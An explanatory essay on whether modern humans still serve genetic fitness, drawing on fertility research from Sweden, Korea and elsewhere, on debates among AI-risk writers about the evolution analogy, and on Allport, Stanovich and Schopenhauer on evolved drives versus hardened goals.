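Evolutionary researchers have proposed two explanations for small families in rich societies. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan argues that people evolved to strive for wealth and status, and to limit their families to get them, because wealth and status used to predict how many of their children would survive and reproduce. In a modern economy nearly all children survive, so the same striving now reduces fitness. Other researchers think small families might still increase fitness in the long run.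 Parents with two well-educated children may have fewer grandchildren, but if the family's advantages pass down the generations, its later members might have more children and make up the loss.

In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested these explanations using data on 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. They used hospital and census records to find out how many children these people's parents had and what work the head of the household did. They then used national registers to trace the cohort's descendants up to the end of 2009.

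Small families did raise the next generation's social position. People from families with seven or more children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations lower and family incomes 0.21 standard deviations lower than people from families with one or two, and they were much less likely to go to university. The parents' own social position had a larger effect than family size, and a small family helped most when the parents were already well placed. The advantage lasted but shrank over the generations, with family size explaining 2.0 per cent of the variation in education among the parents' children and 0.3 per cent among their great-grandchildren.

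These social gains did not lead to more descendants. Beyond the first generation, people descended from small families were no more likely than those descended from large ones to survive to 16 or to marry by 40, and they had no more children. High social position did help in the first generation, mainly because fewer high-status sons stayed childless, but the effect had disappeared by the next generation.

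Goodman and colleagues also estimated the long-term fitness of each member of the cohort. For every living descendant, they calculated how many more children the descendant could expect to have, given their age, sex and existing children. They multiplied this by the share of genes the descendant had inherited from the cohort member, which is a half for a child, a quarter for a grandchild and an eighth for a great-grandchild. A granddaughter who could expect 0.8 more children would add 0.2 to the cohort member's total.

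The correlation between this total and the number of children a cohort member had was 0.84. A high correlation is unsurprising, because people with more children start with more branches of descendants to count. The shape of the relationship is more informative. Fitness rose in almost a straight line with the number of children, whether or not cohort members came from well-placed families. If large families had been at a disadvantage in later generations, fitness should have levelled off or fallen among people with many children. The number of children that would have produced the highest fitness was far above the actual average of 1.7.

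This is strong evidence against the idea that small families lead to more descendants later, at least within four generations. It is weaker support for Kaplan, because nobody recorded why parents had the number of children they did, and some couples with one child may have wanted more. The data also come only from Uppsala, in a country with an unusually generous welfare state and no famine in these years. Inherited wealth might have saved lives during a famine.

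### Cram schools in South Korea

The Swedish study shows that growing up in a small family can raise children's social position without increasing the number of descendants, but it does not measure how much concern for status reduces family size. *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea* (Kim, Tertilt and Yum, 2023) estimates this effect for South Korea, which had 0.78 births per woman in 2022, the lowest national rate in the world. About three quarters of Korean schoolchildren have private lessons, many at cram schools called hagwons, and families spend an average of 9.2 per cent of their income on each child's education.

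Kim and colleagues suspected that parents spend so much partly because other parents do. They tested this using late-night curfews that some regions had imposed on hagwons. Children from richer families were more likely to attend late at night, so the curfews mainly reduced what rich families spent. When spending by the top 15 per cent of households fell by 10 per cent, poorer families cut theirs by about half a percentage point, from an average of around 6 per cent of their household spending. The estimate is much less certain when the analysis allows for changes that affected the whole country in a given year.

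They then built a model in which parents choose how many children to have and how much to spend on each child's education. The satisfaction that parents get from their children is

φ(n) × log(h − χH)

where n is the number of children and φ(n) rises with each additional child, though by less each time. The child's human capital, meaning skills and earning power, is h. H is the average human capital of the top 15 per cent of children, and χ measures how much parents care about the comparison. If χ is 0, only the child's own skills matter.

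Suppose, for illustration, that H is 6. With χ at 0.078, the value that Kim and colleagues settled on, χH is about 0.47. The comparison then makes a small improvement in h worth about 31 per cent more to the parents of a child with an h of 2, but only about 8 per cent more to the parents of a child with an h of 6. Poorer parents therefore have the stronger reason to increase their spending. The comparison also makes having the less skilled child less satisfying, since the logarithm falls from 0.69 to 0.43. Each child now costs more and brings less satisfaction, so parents have fewer. Because the extra spending also raises H, much of it brings no gain in relative position.

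Kim and colleagues fitted the model to women born between 1970 and 1975, then set χ to 0 to see what would happen if parents did not compare their children with others.

| | With comparison | Without comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Children per woman | 1.92 | 2.45 |
| Childless, poorest fifth | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Childless, richest fifth | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| Income spent on education per child, poorest fifth | 13.6% | 5.0% |
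| Income spent on education per child, richest fifth | 10.2% | 6.3% |

The paper's main estimate is that women would have 28 per cent more children without the comparison, but the figure was 16 per cent in an earlier discussion paper and 15 per cent in a version from April 2022. The estimate applies to women who had about 1.9 children each, so it doesn't directly explain why the birth rate has since fallen so much further.

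The parents in the model might not want status itself. Kim and colleagues also tried a version in which parents want their children to win one of a limited number of college places, and got similar results. A parent could want a place because it leads to a secure job rather than because it brings admiration. The curfew evidence fits both motives, since in either case one family's spending puts pressure on other families.

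Something similar may happen outside Korea. In *Policy Concerns in an Era of Low Fertility*, Mahler, Tertilt and Yum (2025) found that, among rich countries, birth rates are lower where parents worry more about giving their children a good education. In the United States, birth rates are lower in counties where poorer people have more well-off Facebook friends, with whom they might compare themselves. The rate was 53.6 births per 1,000 women in a county at the 75th percentile for such friendships and 58.4 in a county at the 25th. Mahler and colleagues call this evidence suggestive rather than causal. Counties with more friendships between rich and poor may differ in many other ways. The study also found no clear relationship between a country's birth rate and the hours its pupils spend in extra lessons.

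### An inherited want with learned targets

In the Korean model, the desire for status is one reason families are smaller. If the model is right, this drive can now work against reproduction, the outcome for which selection favoured it. The sex drive of a man who has had a vasectomy is different, because he still wants sex but that desire isn't why he has no more children. Contraception makes the conflict between status seeking and reproduction easier to act on, since couples can stop at one child and spend everything on her. But von Rueden and Jaeggi suggest that the conflict is older than the pill, because people also had reason to limit their families wherever a child's prospects depended heavily on inherited wealth.

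The Korean parents want status for their children, so the model barely applies to people who want no children. Those people may be just as determined to get a promotion, but pursuing it doesn't reduce the number of children they have, because they would have had none anyway.

Status seeking also differs from hunger and sexual desire in that people have to learn more about what will satisfy it. Babies like sweet things without being taught, but people have to learn to want a doctorate or 10,000 followers. Anderson and colleagues give many examples of how the sources of status vary. Hunting skill earns respect in many small-scale societies, and creativity earns it in a design firm. In a university research group in the 1950s, status depended most on technical ability and was unrelated to income. People in the United States tend to seek status by showing competence, and Latin Americans by showing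 generosity. Among the Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon, men who earn more money spend a larger share of it on things like watches and radios.

Selection is unlikely to have produced a separate desire for each of these, because what a group admires can change within a lifetime, far faster than genes can. A general desire for respect, together with an ability to learn what earns it, would have helped men reproduce in any group where respected men had more children. Hunting skill, wealth and political influence predicted reproductive success about equally well, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

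If the explanation is right, a degree or a job title is a secondary reward that depends on other people's admiration. A title that everyone in the office receives should soon lose its appeal, and those who wanted it would probably look for another way to stand out. The desire for respect does not in itself favour small families. In a community that admired parents of eight, it could lead people to have more children than they would otherwise choose.

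## How far people have stopped serving genetic fitness

Whether people still serve genetic fitness can mean three different things: whether they aim at it, whether their drives still produce descendants, or whether the human species is successful by some biological measure. A couple with six children may never have thought about fitness, and a species can multiply while many of its members choose to have no children. Contraception, small families and years spent chasing promotion can make it look as if people have abandoned fitness, but they don't settle all three questions.

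### Whether anyone aims at fitness

In 2022 Nate Soares, who works on the risks of artificial intelligence, proposed some thought experiments to show that people don't pursue inclusive fitness. In one, someone offers to replace a person's enjoyment of scenery and art with a module that calculates which places are safe and have plenty of food. Enjoying the sight of a green valley may once have helped people settle in such places, but the module would find them more reliably. The offer also includes an adjustment that cancels any loss of attractiveness to partners. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept, but Soares would refuse.

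Most people would probably refuse too, which suggests that they value beauty for itself, but fitness could still be one of their aims. A woman who wants to be rich might turn down a higher salary if taking it meant never enjoying music again, and she would still want to be rich. Some people would also refuse just because they don't want anyone altering their brain. Soares anticipates this and asks readers to check whether their own reasons for refusing include how many descendants they would have at all.

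In another thought experiment, parents imagine that their children could leave their bodies and live on in silicon, without genomes. Soares doubts that parents would say this destroyed almost everything of value. This is a better test because it removes the genes but keeps the child. However, it only concerns children whom their parents already love. People deciding whether to have a baby may care more about genetic relatedness. Many couples try fertility treatment before they consider adoption, though they may also want a pregnancy or a newborn.

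Finally, Soares asks whether a person would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used the same atoms to spread that person's genes as effectively as possible. Someone whose only final end was fitness could hardly imagine a better offer, but to almost everyone else it sounds horrible. This reaction shows only that fitness isn't an end that overrides all others. A devoted cellist would also refuse to die so that a machine could play the cello better, even though she cares about music.

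*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), an essay on the use of evolution in arguments about AI, argues that most people do want their genes to spread. It distinguishes two meanings of "gene". A molecular gene is a stretch of DNA, while a Mendelian gene is a unit of heredity, whatever it is made of. The essay argues that fitness concerns the spread of heritable traits rather than copies of a molecule, because animals could easily make more copies by packing extra genomes into every cell, and they don't. On this view, a person who wants children who take after them already wants what fitness measures.

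The essay is right about molecules, and this weakens the example of the children in silicon, since their traits might continue there. It also helps explain how people could want their genes to spread before anyone had heard of genetics, just as they wanted water before they knew it was H₂O.

Wanting children who take after you is different from wanting genetic fitness. Many parents are content with two children, while fitness has no such limit. Parents also hope that a child will inherit their sense of humour and not their asthma, but gene variants that contribute to asthma count towards fitness as much as any others. And fitness is relative, so a person who aimed at it would be pleased that strangers were having fewer children, but few parents take any interest in this.

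Some people in the past may have come closer to pursuing genetic fitness. Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, points to the nobility's concern with bloodlines and to the old command to be fruitful and multiply. A duke who arranges marriages to continue his line does want descendants for their own sake. But noble families usually also cared about their name, title and land, and a duke who disowns his illegitimate children to protect these reduces his genetic fitness.

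In *Against Nature*, the psychologist Steven Pinker writes that no human being or animal really strives to spread its genes, apart from a few "weirdos" such as the donors to a sperm bank for Nobel Prize winners and a fertility doctor who inseminated patients with his own semen. Even these men might have had other motives, such as vanity. Ordinary men's behavior is stronger evidence. Donating sperm is a very easy way to have many children, yet sperm banks commonly pay their donors, whereas men who wanted fitness as much as they want sex would pay to donate.

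Times Higher Education's *A Stone Age mind-blower* quotes Pinker describing himself as voluntarily childless, having spent his biological resources on reading, research, friends and jogging in circles. He says that by Darwinian standards he is a "horrible mistake", but "if my genes don't like it, they can go jump in the lake." Although one man's remark can't show what everyone wants, it does show that a person can know why his desires evolved without wanting to pass on his genes.

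### Births and the wish for children

Sexual desire can produce children even when nobody intends to have them. The usual measure of how many children people have is the total fertility rate, the number a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years and gave birth at the rates of a single year. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the world rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself, or more where many girls die before they can have children.

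Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) think in *Terra Incognita* that global fertility is probably below replacement as of 2026, which they say has never happened before, even in wars or pandemics. The Population Reference Bureau's *Beyond the Headlines* reports that two thirds of people live in countries with fertility rates below 2.1 children per woman, but that rates within Africa alone range from 1.2 in Mauritius to 6.0 in Chad. EconoFact's *How Do Fertility Rates Affect US Fiscal Sustainability?* (2026) reports that the US rate reached a record low of 1.57 in 2025.

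People's drives still lead to children, though fewer than they used to. Fitness depends on how many descendants someone has compared with everyone else, so a low average number of children doesn't mean that each person's fitness is low. Where women have 1.57 children on average, a mother of two is above average.

Fertility rates for a single year can mislead, because they fall when women put off having children. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) therefore look at how many children women born in the same period have had over their lifetimes. These numbers have fallen too, and where they have become low, they have not recovered. More women are having no children, and mothers are having fewer.

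Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick studied fertility in 236 countries since 1950 and found that the recent fall is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. They don't think any of the usual explanations can account for this. They conjecture that modern life, with its large organisations and formal credentials, makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. The part of the trend that countries share peaked in 1978 and has declined since, which a post on the blog Marginal Revolution suggests could be a delayed effect of birth control. Small changes in behaviour also have large effects, because children come in whole numbers. If every second woman has one child fewer, the average falls from 1.8 to 1.3.

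The rise in childlessness doesn't show how many people chose it, because some childless people never found a partner, couldn't conceive, or waited too long. Some evidence also suggests that Americans would like more children than they have. *The Demographic Dead End* (2026), from the Institute for Family Studies, which wants to raise birth rates, reports that most Americans want a rate of 2.4 children per woman, about 0.8 above the actual rate. But people can name an ideal family size without wanting it very much, and their answers may partly reflect what they think a family should look like.

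The wish for children seems to be a drive separate from sexual desire, since people can have either without the other. Couples who can't conceive may go through years of unpleasant treatment to have a baby. This wish is also the closest most people come to wanting descendants, a desire the economists' models left unexplained. But people usually want a child to bring up. Adoption can satisfy that wish without adding to the parents' fitness, while an anonymous sperm donor may have twenty children and still want one to raise.

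How much people want children varies, and part of the variation is genetic. Heritability is the share of the differences in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) cites a study of Americans that found heritabilities between 0.24 and 0.76 for people's desired, ideal and expected numbers of children. A heritability of 0.5 would not mean that genes fix half of any one person's wish, and heritability does not measure how strong the wish is on average.

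Before contraception, how much people wanted children may have made little difference to how many they had. If a stronger wish for children had always led to more of them, selection should have removed most of the variation in that wish long ago. As a commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias puts it, enjoying sex was once enough to ensure that people had children. Ancestors who loved babies probably looked after them better, but those who didn't still had them.

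### Eight billion people

Cannell accepts that individuals often fail to maximise their fitness but considers this irrelevant. He thinks the right test is how many copies of human genes exist. He scores humans above 10,000 on this measure, compared with 1 for a typical species of great ape. In his view, evolution produced a brain with dangerous new abilities, and as a result humans replicated on a large scale more successfully than any other recent species.

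He adds that if intelligence tended to make a species lose interest in reproducing, there should be ruins left by dinosaurs or elephants that built cities and then died out. He recognises that people could only find themselves in a lineage that had survived, but says they could still have found the remains of others that hadn't. The missing ruins are weak evidence, though, because they would also be missing if no other species had ever become intelligent enough to build a city, which is what biologists generally believe. That leaves humans as the only case, and they have had widespread effective contraception for only two or three generations.

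The main objection in the comments on Cannell's essay is that selection increases the frequency of some variants relative to others, rather than the total number of genes, and can do this while the population shrinks. One commenter imagines a variant whose carriers have slightly more offspring than other members of the species, even though each copy slightly lowers everyone's number of offspring.

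Selection can favour a variant that ends up shrinking the population, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in a species that reproduces without sex, a share p of the population carries the variant. Non-carriers leave 1.10 − 0.2p offspring each, and carriers leave 0.05 more. Before the variant appears, everyone leaves 1.10 and the population grows by 10 per cent a generation. Carriers always leave more offspring than non-carriers, so selection favours the variant at every step and p rises towards 1. When p reaches 1, everyone leaves 0.95 and the population shrinks by 5 per cent a generation.

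Cannell replies that a variant would get a perfect score on the relative measure if it reached a frequency of 100 per cent while cutting the population from a million to ten, and that nobody would call this success. He also argues that groups with such variants die out, so selection acts between groups and species as well as within them. His critic answers that selection within a population is far stronger. The relative measure is the one that explains how drives such as hunger evolved, but it makes little sense to ask whether humans as a whole have succeeded on it, because when one human variant becomes more frequent, another becomes less so.

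Cannell is right that humans are very numerous, but we can infer almost nothing from this about what humans want. Another commenter says that cattle are the only mammals more successful than humans by total body mass. Cattle are so numerous because people breed them for food, so their numbers are clearly not evidence that cows are good at pursuing fitness.

Wanting something more doesn't always produce more of it. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* suggests, for example, that a stronger urge to reproduce might have left fewer people alive today, because people who cared about little else might never have developed industry, which allowed the population to grow so much. The essay treats this claim as speculative, and a commenter objects that nobody could measure it.

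In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, Katja Grace suggests that natural selection in the broadest sense favours whatever tends to exist, not just genes. The world fills up with things that start easily, last, or make many copies of themselves, including ideas, tools and rocks at the bottom of mountains. By that standard, humans might do remarkably well, since they could spread to other stars and last an extremely long time. Grace finds this surprising because people's urges evolved for life 200,000 years ago. She doesn't say that humans are certain to survive, or that they are trying as hard as they could.

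One reply is that this argument relies on group selection, because selection will favour individuals whose share of their group is rising even if they are driving the group to extinction. Another is that humans might last without having inherited any aim of lasting. Survival and more territory are useful for nearly every goal, so even creatures that wanted only art and good food would have reason to seek them.

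A more basic difficulty is that the past doesn't determine which description of selection is correct. Everything that selection has favoured in animals so far was made of DNA, so a standard that counts DNA and one that counts any durable pattern fit evolutionary history equally well. If people replaced their DNA with some other material, they would fail the first standard and meet the second. Grace can choose the second, but it is so broad that hardly anything could fail it. One commenter points out that even a universe that had run down completely would meet it, since it would stay that way for a very long time.

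Falling birth rates also make population size a less reassuring measure of success than it was when Cannell was writing. IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* summarises the UN's 2024 projections, which put the population's peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect the peak in 2056. A population that has peaked is a long way from extinction, but whether it keeps falling depends partly on how selection acts on the people who still have children.

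### Whether selection will refit the drives

Cannell expects selection to correct the problem. If the existing drives stop producing enough children, the genes of people who want children for their own sake should become more common. The economists Collins and Page have tried to estimate how fast something like this could happen.

Before birth rates fell, the heritability of family size was close to zero. In modern populations, most estimates are between 0.2 and 0.4. In 1930, the geneticist Ronald Fisher found that a woman had, on average, 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had had, and 0.11 more for each extra child her grandmother had had. He inferred a heritability of 0.4. Later studies compared identical and fraternal twins to separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing, and also found a genetic effect. Collins and Page suggest that genetic differences began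 to affect family size because of contraception and new attitudes to how many children to have.

People from large families make up a large share of each generation, and they have more children themselves. Among Danes born in 1968 and 1969, the 8.8 per cent who had at least four siblings accounted for 15.1 per cent of the group's births up to 1994. Collins and Page also cite evidence that selection is now acting on the ages at which women first menstruate, first give birth and reach menopause. In the British data, gene variants associated with same-sex behaviour have been linked to having fewer children since the 1960s, which also suggests present-day selection.

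To project birth rates, Collins and Page borrow an equation that breeders use for cattle and crops:

Δf = (h²/g) × (θ − f)

Here f is the average number of children per woman, and Δf is its change over five years. The heritability, h², is 0.3, and g is the number of five-year periods in a generation, assumed to be six. The average size of the family that a child comes from is θ. It is larger than f because a family with six children contributes all six to the average, while a childless woman contributes none.

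They assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern births would follow if they occurred independently at a constant average rate. For any Poisson distribution, θ is exactly f + 1. The equation then reduces to 0.3/6, so the birth rate rises by 0.05 every five years, or 0.3 in a generation, however low it starts. A country at the present American rate of 1.57 would return to 2.1 in a little over fifty years.

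| Median projection for 2095–2100 | Without heritability | With heritability |
|---|---|---|
| Children per woman, world | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Children per woman, Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| Children per woman, North America | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population in 2100 | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |

Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?* notes that the world rate in this projection falls until about 2060, then starts to rise after more countries have completed the change to small families.

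The steady rise is also the model's weak point. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, object that it implies birth rates should always rise in countries that have already made that change, and in the last half century they haven't. The American rate has fallen almost every year since the recession of 2008. The model cannot represent a new fashion for smaller families, though Collins and Page say that cultural change could speed up or slow the recovery.

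Arenberg and colleagues also show that a population can shrink for ever even if one group in it has many children and tends to pass on its high fertility. In their example, women of a high-fertility type have 1.2 daughters on average and women of a low-fertility type have 0.33. Four fifths of the high type's daughters and three quarters of the low type's share their mother's type. Each high-type woman therefore has an average of only 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 high-type daughters. Some daughters of low-type mothers switch to the high type, but too few to make up the difference, and the whole population eventually shrinks by about 1.3 per cent a generation. If nine tenths of the high type's daughters shared their mother's type, the population would grow, so the result depends on numbers whose future values nobody knows.

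Their other evidence is that birth rates are falling among the groups that are supposed to bring about the recovery. In 46 of 48 mostly developing countries, women born more recently had fewer children by age 30. The same was true in all 16 groups of Indian women, divided by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a town. Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but family size fell by about a fifth in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. Many children of religious parents also stop being religious.

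Whether small families remain normal depends on whether the habit spreads from person to person faster than selection restores large families. Vogl (2020), in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, cites an older argument that small families could only have become normal this way. Culture has had much the stronger influence so far, and his survey data suggest that the tendency of large families to produce more large families has had only a small effect in the past. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect at most a small rebound in fertility, as women who have postponed births catch up, but they accept that a change in the make-up of the population could prove them wrong.

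Selection could eventually lead to larger families if culture stopped changing, but cultural change might also alter which genes have that effect. A variant that leads to large families by making people careless with the pill would lose its advantage if most women switched to an implant that works for years. One that makes people love babies might keep its advantage for longer. Collins and Page take no position on which traits explain the heritability of family size, but they mention the preference for children, conscientiousness, the ability to attract a partner, and physical fertility.

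A trait can lead people to have more children without being a desire for fitness. Steven Pinker joked that if birth-control pills had grown on trees in the Pleistocene, people might have evolved to fear them like venomous spiders (quoted in the Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter's *Top 20 Steven Pinker Quotes*). People with that fear would have more children without being any more interested in their genes. Similarly, selection for a stronger love of babies would produce people who wanted babies very much, some of whom would be happy to adopt.

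## Whether evolved drives behave like hardened instrumental goals

A man who took up running on his doctor's advice and now runs for its own sake has a hardened goal. His love of running, like the sexual desire of someone on the pill, persists without the outcome that explains why it exists. Treating evolved drives as hardened goals, with natural selection in place of the doctor, works fairly well for how these wants affect behaviour now, but it fails for how they began.

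### How a means becomes an end

The classic account of hardening is Gordon Allport's *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). Allport, an American personality psychologist, objected to theories that traced every adult motive to a few shared instincts. The psychologist William McDougall, for instance, derived both an old man's philanthropy and a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac from the parental instinct. Allport thought adult motives were far too varied for this. In his view, each motive grows out of an earlier one and then becomes independent of it, as a tree stops depending on its seed, so that the bond between them is "historical, not functional."

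Most of his examples come from everyday life. A sailor first goes to sea to earn a living, and still longs for it years later as a wealthy banker. A musician practises hard because somebody sneered at his playing, and goes on to love his instrument when nobody can sneer at him any more. A good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work loses him money.

Allport also cites experiments on animals. Rats that learn a habit while hungry often perform it when they are full. In a study by W. C. Olson, experimenters irritated rats' ears with collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, and did so again four days later. The rats cleaned their ears more than untreated rats did, and were still doing so a month after the experiment began, when a microscope showed no irritation. This shows that behaviour can outlast its original cause, but the cleaning may have been only a habit.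 Nothing suggests that the rats would have looked for another way to clean their ears if they couldn't use their paws, whereas the banker who misses the sea can find a new way to satisfy that desire, such as buying a boat.

The banker is a better example of a goal, but he may long for the sea because he misses something else, such as being young or having no office to go to. The workman may enjoy knowing that his work is better than his competitors'. Allport offers no evidence against such explanations, so his examples show that people's original reasons for an activity can disappear, but not that the activity has become an end in itself.

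Allport's example of a reluctant mother has a different problem. She doesn't want her baby and looks after it only because she fears the neighbours and the law. In time she comes to love the child, and she stands by him even when he grows up to be a criminal who drains her savings. Allport counts this as a means that became an end. But looking after a baby might also trigger an evolved tendency to become attached to it. In that case, no instrumental goal hardened, and her fear only kept her near the baby long enough for the attachment to form.

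McDougall had already objected to an earlier version of the theory. If means could turn into motives, he argued, the skills people practise most should motivate them most, yet hardly anyone walks or gets dressed for the love of it. Allport replied that a skill motivates people only while they are still improving at it. Toddlers walk for the sake of walking, and learner drivers are keen to drive, but once these skills become automatic, people use them only for other ends. Art and science can hold someone's interest for life because nobody ever finishes them. This is a plausible answer for the musician and the runner, but it doesn't explain Olson's rats, which had no skill left to perfect.

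Allport's principle of functional autonomy also covers more than hardened instrumental goals. Allport mentions W. E. Leonard, who wrote a book about his own phobia and traced it to a frightening encounter with a locomotive. Leonard could explain why he had been frightened then, but not why he was still frightened. He had never adopted the fear as a means to anything. It resembles an evolved drive in that he didn't reason his way into it, and learning where it came from didn't remove it.

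### Six tests

The table compares an ordinary instrumental goal (the commuter who wants to catch the 8.15 to get to work), a hardened goal (the runner) and an evolved drive (a person who uses contraception and wants sex). "The end" means the outcome that explains why each want exists: getting to work, lower blood pressure and reproduction.

| Test | Instrumental goal (catching the train) | Hardened goal (running) | Evolved drive (sexual desire) |
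|---|---|---|---|
| Did the person once represent the end? | Yes, and still does | Yes | Not as part of the drive |
| Did the person adopt the want by reasoning? | Yes | Yes, as a means | No |
| Does it fade when the person learns that it no longer serves the end? | Yes | No | No |
| Does it lead to new plans? | Yes, if they serve the end | Yes | Yes |
| Does satisfaction or a drug reduce it? | Reaching the end stops it | Satisfaction rarely ends it for good | Yes, both can |
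| Does the person endorse it? | For as long as they endorse the end | Often | Often |

The evolved drive differs from the hardened goal on the first two tests, which concern the past, but matches it on the next two, which concern present behaviour. The runner kept running after learning about the blood-pressure pill, and men usually still want sex after a vasectomy.

A goal differs from a habit because it leads people to make new plans when the old ones fail. A commuter whose train doesn't come looks for a bus, and a runner who moves to a city with no parks may join a gym. Sexual desire is like a goal in this way, since it leads people to learn languages, cross continents and buy contraceptives. Contraception is a plan that helps people satisfy the drive while preventing reproduction, the outcome for which selection favoured it.

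Asking whether a want can be satisfied, or weakened by a drug, is a less useful test. A meal ends hunger for a few hours, semaglutide weakens it for as long as treatment lasts, and a loss of testosterone usually reduces sexual desire. According to Allport, lasting interests are never satisfied the way hunger is, but gaining respect doesn't seem to reduce the desire for status either. A drug that made everything less enjoyable would probably affect the runner too. Hunger is unusual in having specific signals that a drug can imitate, and many other wants, evolved or acquired, may have no such signals.

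Whether people endorse a want doesn't show whether it is an evolved drive or a hardened instrumental goal. Philosophy for Life's *Keith Stanovich and The Robot's Rebellion* gives the example of a heroin addict who would prefer not to prefer heroin. A dieter may wish she didn't crave cake, and a miser may be ashamed of his meanness but still unable to spend. Most people are happy to have their sexual desire, whether or not they want children. People judge a want by how it affects their life now, and only occasionally by how they came to have it.

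### The case for likeness and the case against

The resemblance matters more than the difference for predicting what people will do. Somebody who met the runner today, without knowing his history, would see a man who plans his week around running and can't be argued out of it with facts about blood pressure. They would see the same stubbornness in a person who wants sex but not children. Greater intelligence doesn't make either desire disappear, and mostly helps people satisfy it. Allport thought psychologists should study motives as they are now, because tracing a motive to childhood often fails to change it.

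He came close to saying that present behaviour can't distinguish an instinct from an acquired motive. He argued that if curiosity or maternal love turned out not to be innate, it must be an acquired motive with all the force that people attribute to instincts. An acquired motive and an instinct could therefore feel the same to the person who has them.

However, a hardened goal must at first have depended on its original reason. If the runner had learned about the pill in his first week, he would probably have stopped running. He needed months or years of running before he could want to run without that reason. Sexual desire doesn't start out this way. Teenagers who learn about contraception long before they first feel desire still come to feel it, and they don't need to spend years having sex in order to conceive before they can want it for its own sake.

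It is also hard to say what the drive has become independent of. The runner's concern about his blood pressure could once have made him start running, stop or switch to swimming. Sexual desire has never depended on a person's concern about reproductive fitness in that way, so contraception doesn't end any such dependence.

In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), Keith Stanovich, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto, describes genes and people using two terms from the biologist Richard Dawkins. Genes are "replicators", which make copies of themselves and succeed if their share among competitors increases. People are "vehicles", which the replicators built and which carry them around. Stanovich says that humans exist because they once served their genes' interests, but that reasoning provides an "escape hatch" through which people can choose their own goals. He calls the insights and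 mental reforms needed for this the robot's rebellion. Prospect's review of the book, *what drives the human*, gives the example of contraception, which lets people pursue their own goal of pleasure while frustrating the genes' goal.

One advantage of this picture is that a gene's interests can conflict with a person's without anyone having to represent fitness. A gene's "interest" is only whatever would increase its share of the gene pool. Drought is bad for a cactus in much the same way, even though a cactus can't think about drought.

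The word "rebellion" is more misleading, since it suggests that people once took orders from their genes. Couples who use condoms are acting on the same desire their ancestors had. The word better fits people who resist a drive, such as a dieter who refuses cake. Stanovich says he chose his vocabulary to disturb readers, because he thinks they won't try to reform their thinking unless the facts alarm them. A goal that a person pursues independently of their genes' interests also isn't necessarily good for that person. Metapsychology's *The Robot's Rebellion* points out that a drug addict may want to go on taking drugs.

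### Whether desire is secretly about children

The argument that evolved drives are unlike hardened instrumental goals assumes that people who want sex aren't unknowingly aiming at reproduction. But in *Metaphysics Of Love*, the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer argues that the real aim of every love affair is a particular child, even though the lovers don't know it. He believed that people act reliably only for their own benefit, so nature gives a man the illusion that one woman will make him happier than any other could. The man pursues her for his own sake, and in doing so serves the species. Schopenhauer compares the man's careful choice to an insect's search for the right place to lay its eggs.

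Schopenhauer thought that humans, unlike insects, could understand what the sexual instinct was for but wouldn't pursue that end hard enough at their own expense. In the economists' explanation, selection produced a liking for sex because the creature lacks information about what leads to descendants. Schopenhauer thought even a perfectly informed man would need the illusion that he was serving his own interests, because what is good for the species may be bad for him. The two explanations are compatible, and together they give two reasons why selection would favor a liking for sex over leaving reproduction to people's own calculations.

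But in Schopenhauer's theory, the lover doesn't have that end in mind. He says that instinct works as if it had a conception of an end, without having one. He attributes the thinking to a "genius of the species", which considers each couple and meditates on the child they might have. Natural selection makes some variants more common than others, but it can't imagine a future child or deceive anyone.

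His talk of an illusion fits some kinds of love better than others. A man who throws away his career for a woman, sure that nobody else could make him happy, may well be mistaken. But someone who wants sex needn't be mistaken about anything. A woman on the pill may know why her desire evolved, expect to enjoy herself, and be right. Some illusions do survive knowledge, as when a straight stick in water looks bent to people who know it is straight. But that illusion involves a false appearance, and the pleasure she expects is real.

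Schopenhauer says that love ends when its hidden purpose fails, for instance because the woman turns out to be infertile. If sexual desire worked this way, it should fall sharply after a vasectomy, but it doesn't. The vasectomy studies don't refute him directly, because he was writing about passionate love for one person, which they didn't measure. But many couples remain devoted to each other after learning that they can't have children.

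Modern teleological theories of mental content pose a harder problem. These theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* surveys, hold that what a thought or desire is about depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. Their supporters usually take a thing's function to be whatever selection favoured it for doing. Selection favoured sexual desire because it led to children, so perhaps sexual desire is about children after all, whatever the person who has it thinks.

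Ruth Millikan, who helped develop this approach, distinguishes having a purpose from thinking of it. In *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, she defines the biological purpose of a behaviour as the beneficial effects it had often enough in the past to help explain why the species still has the mechanism behind it. One purpose of blinking is to keep sand out of the eyes, but an animal needn't think about sand to blink. Learning can produce such purposes too. Suppose one person smiles whenever another blinks, and the person blinking comes to do it more often as a result. According to Millikan, the blinking now has the purpose of producing smiles, even if the person blinking never thinks about smiles.

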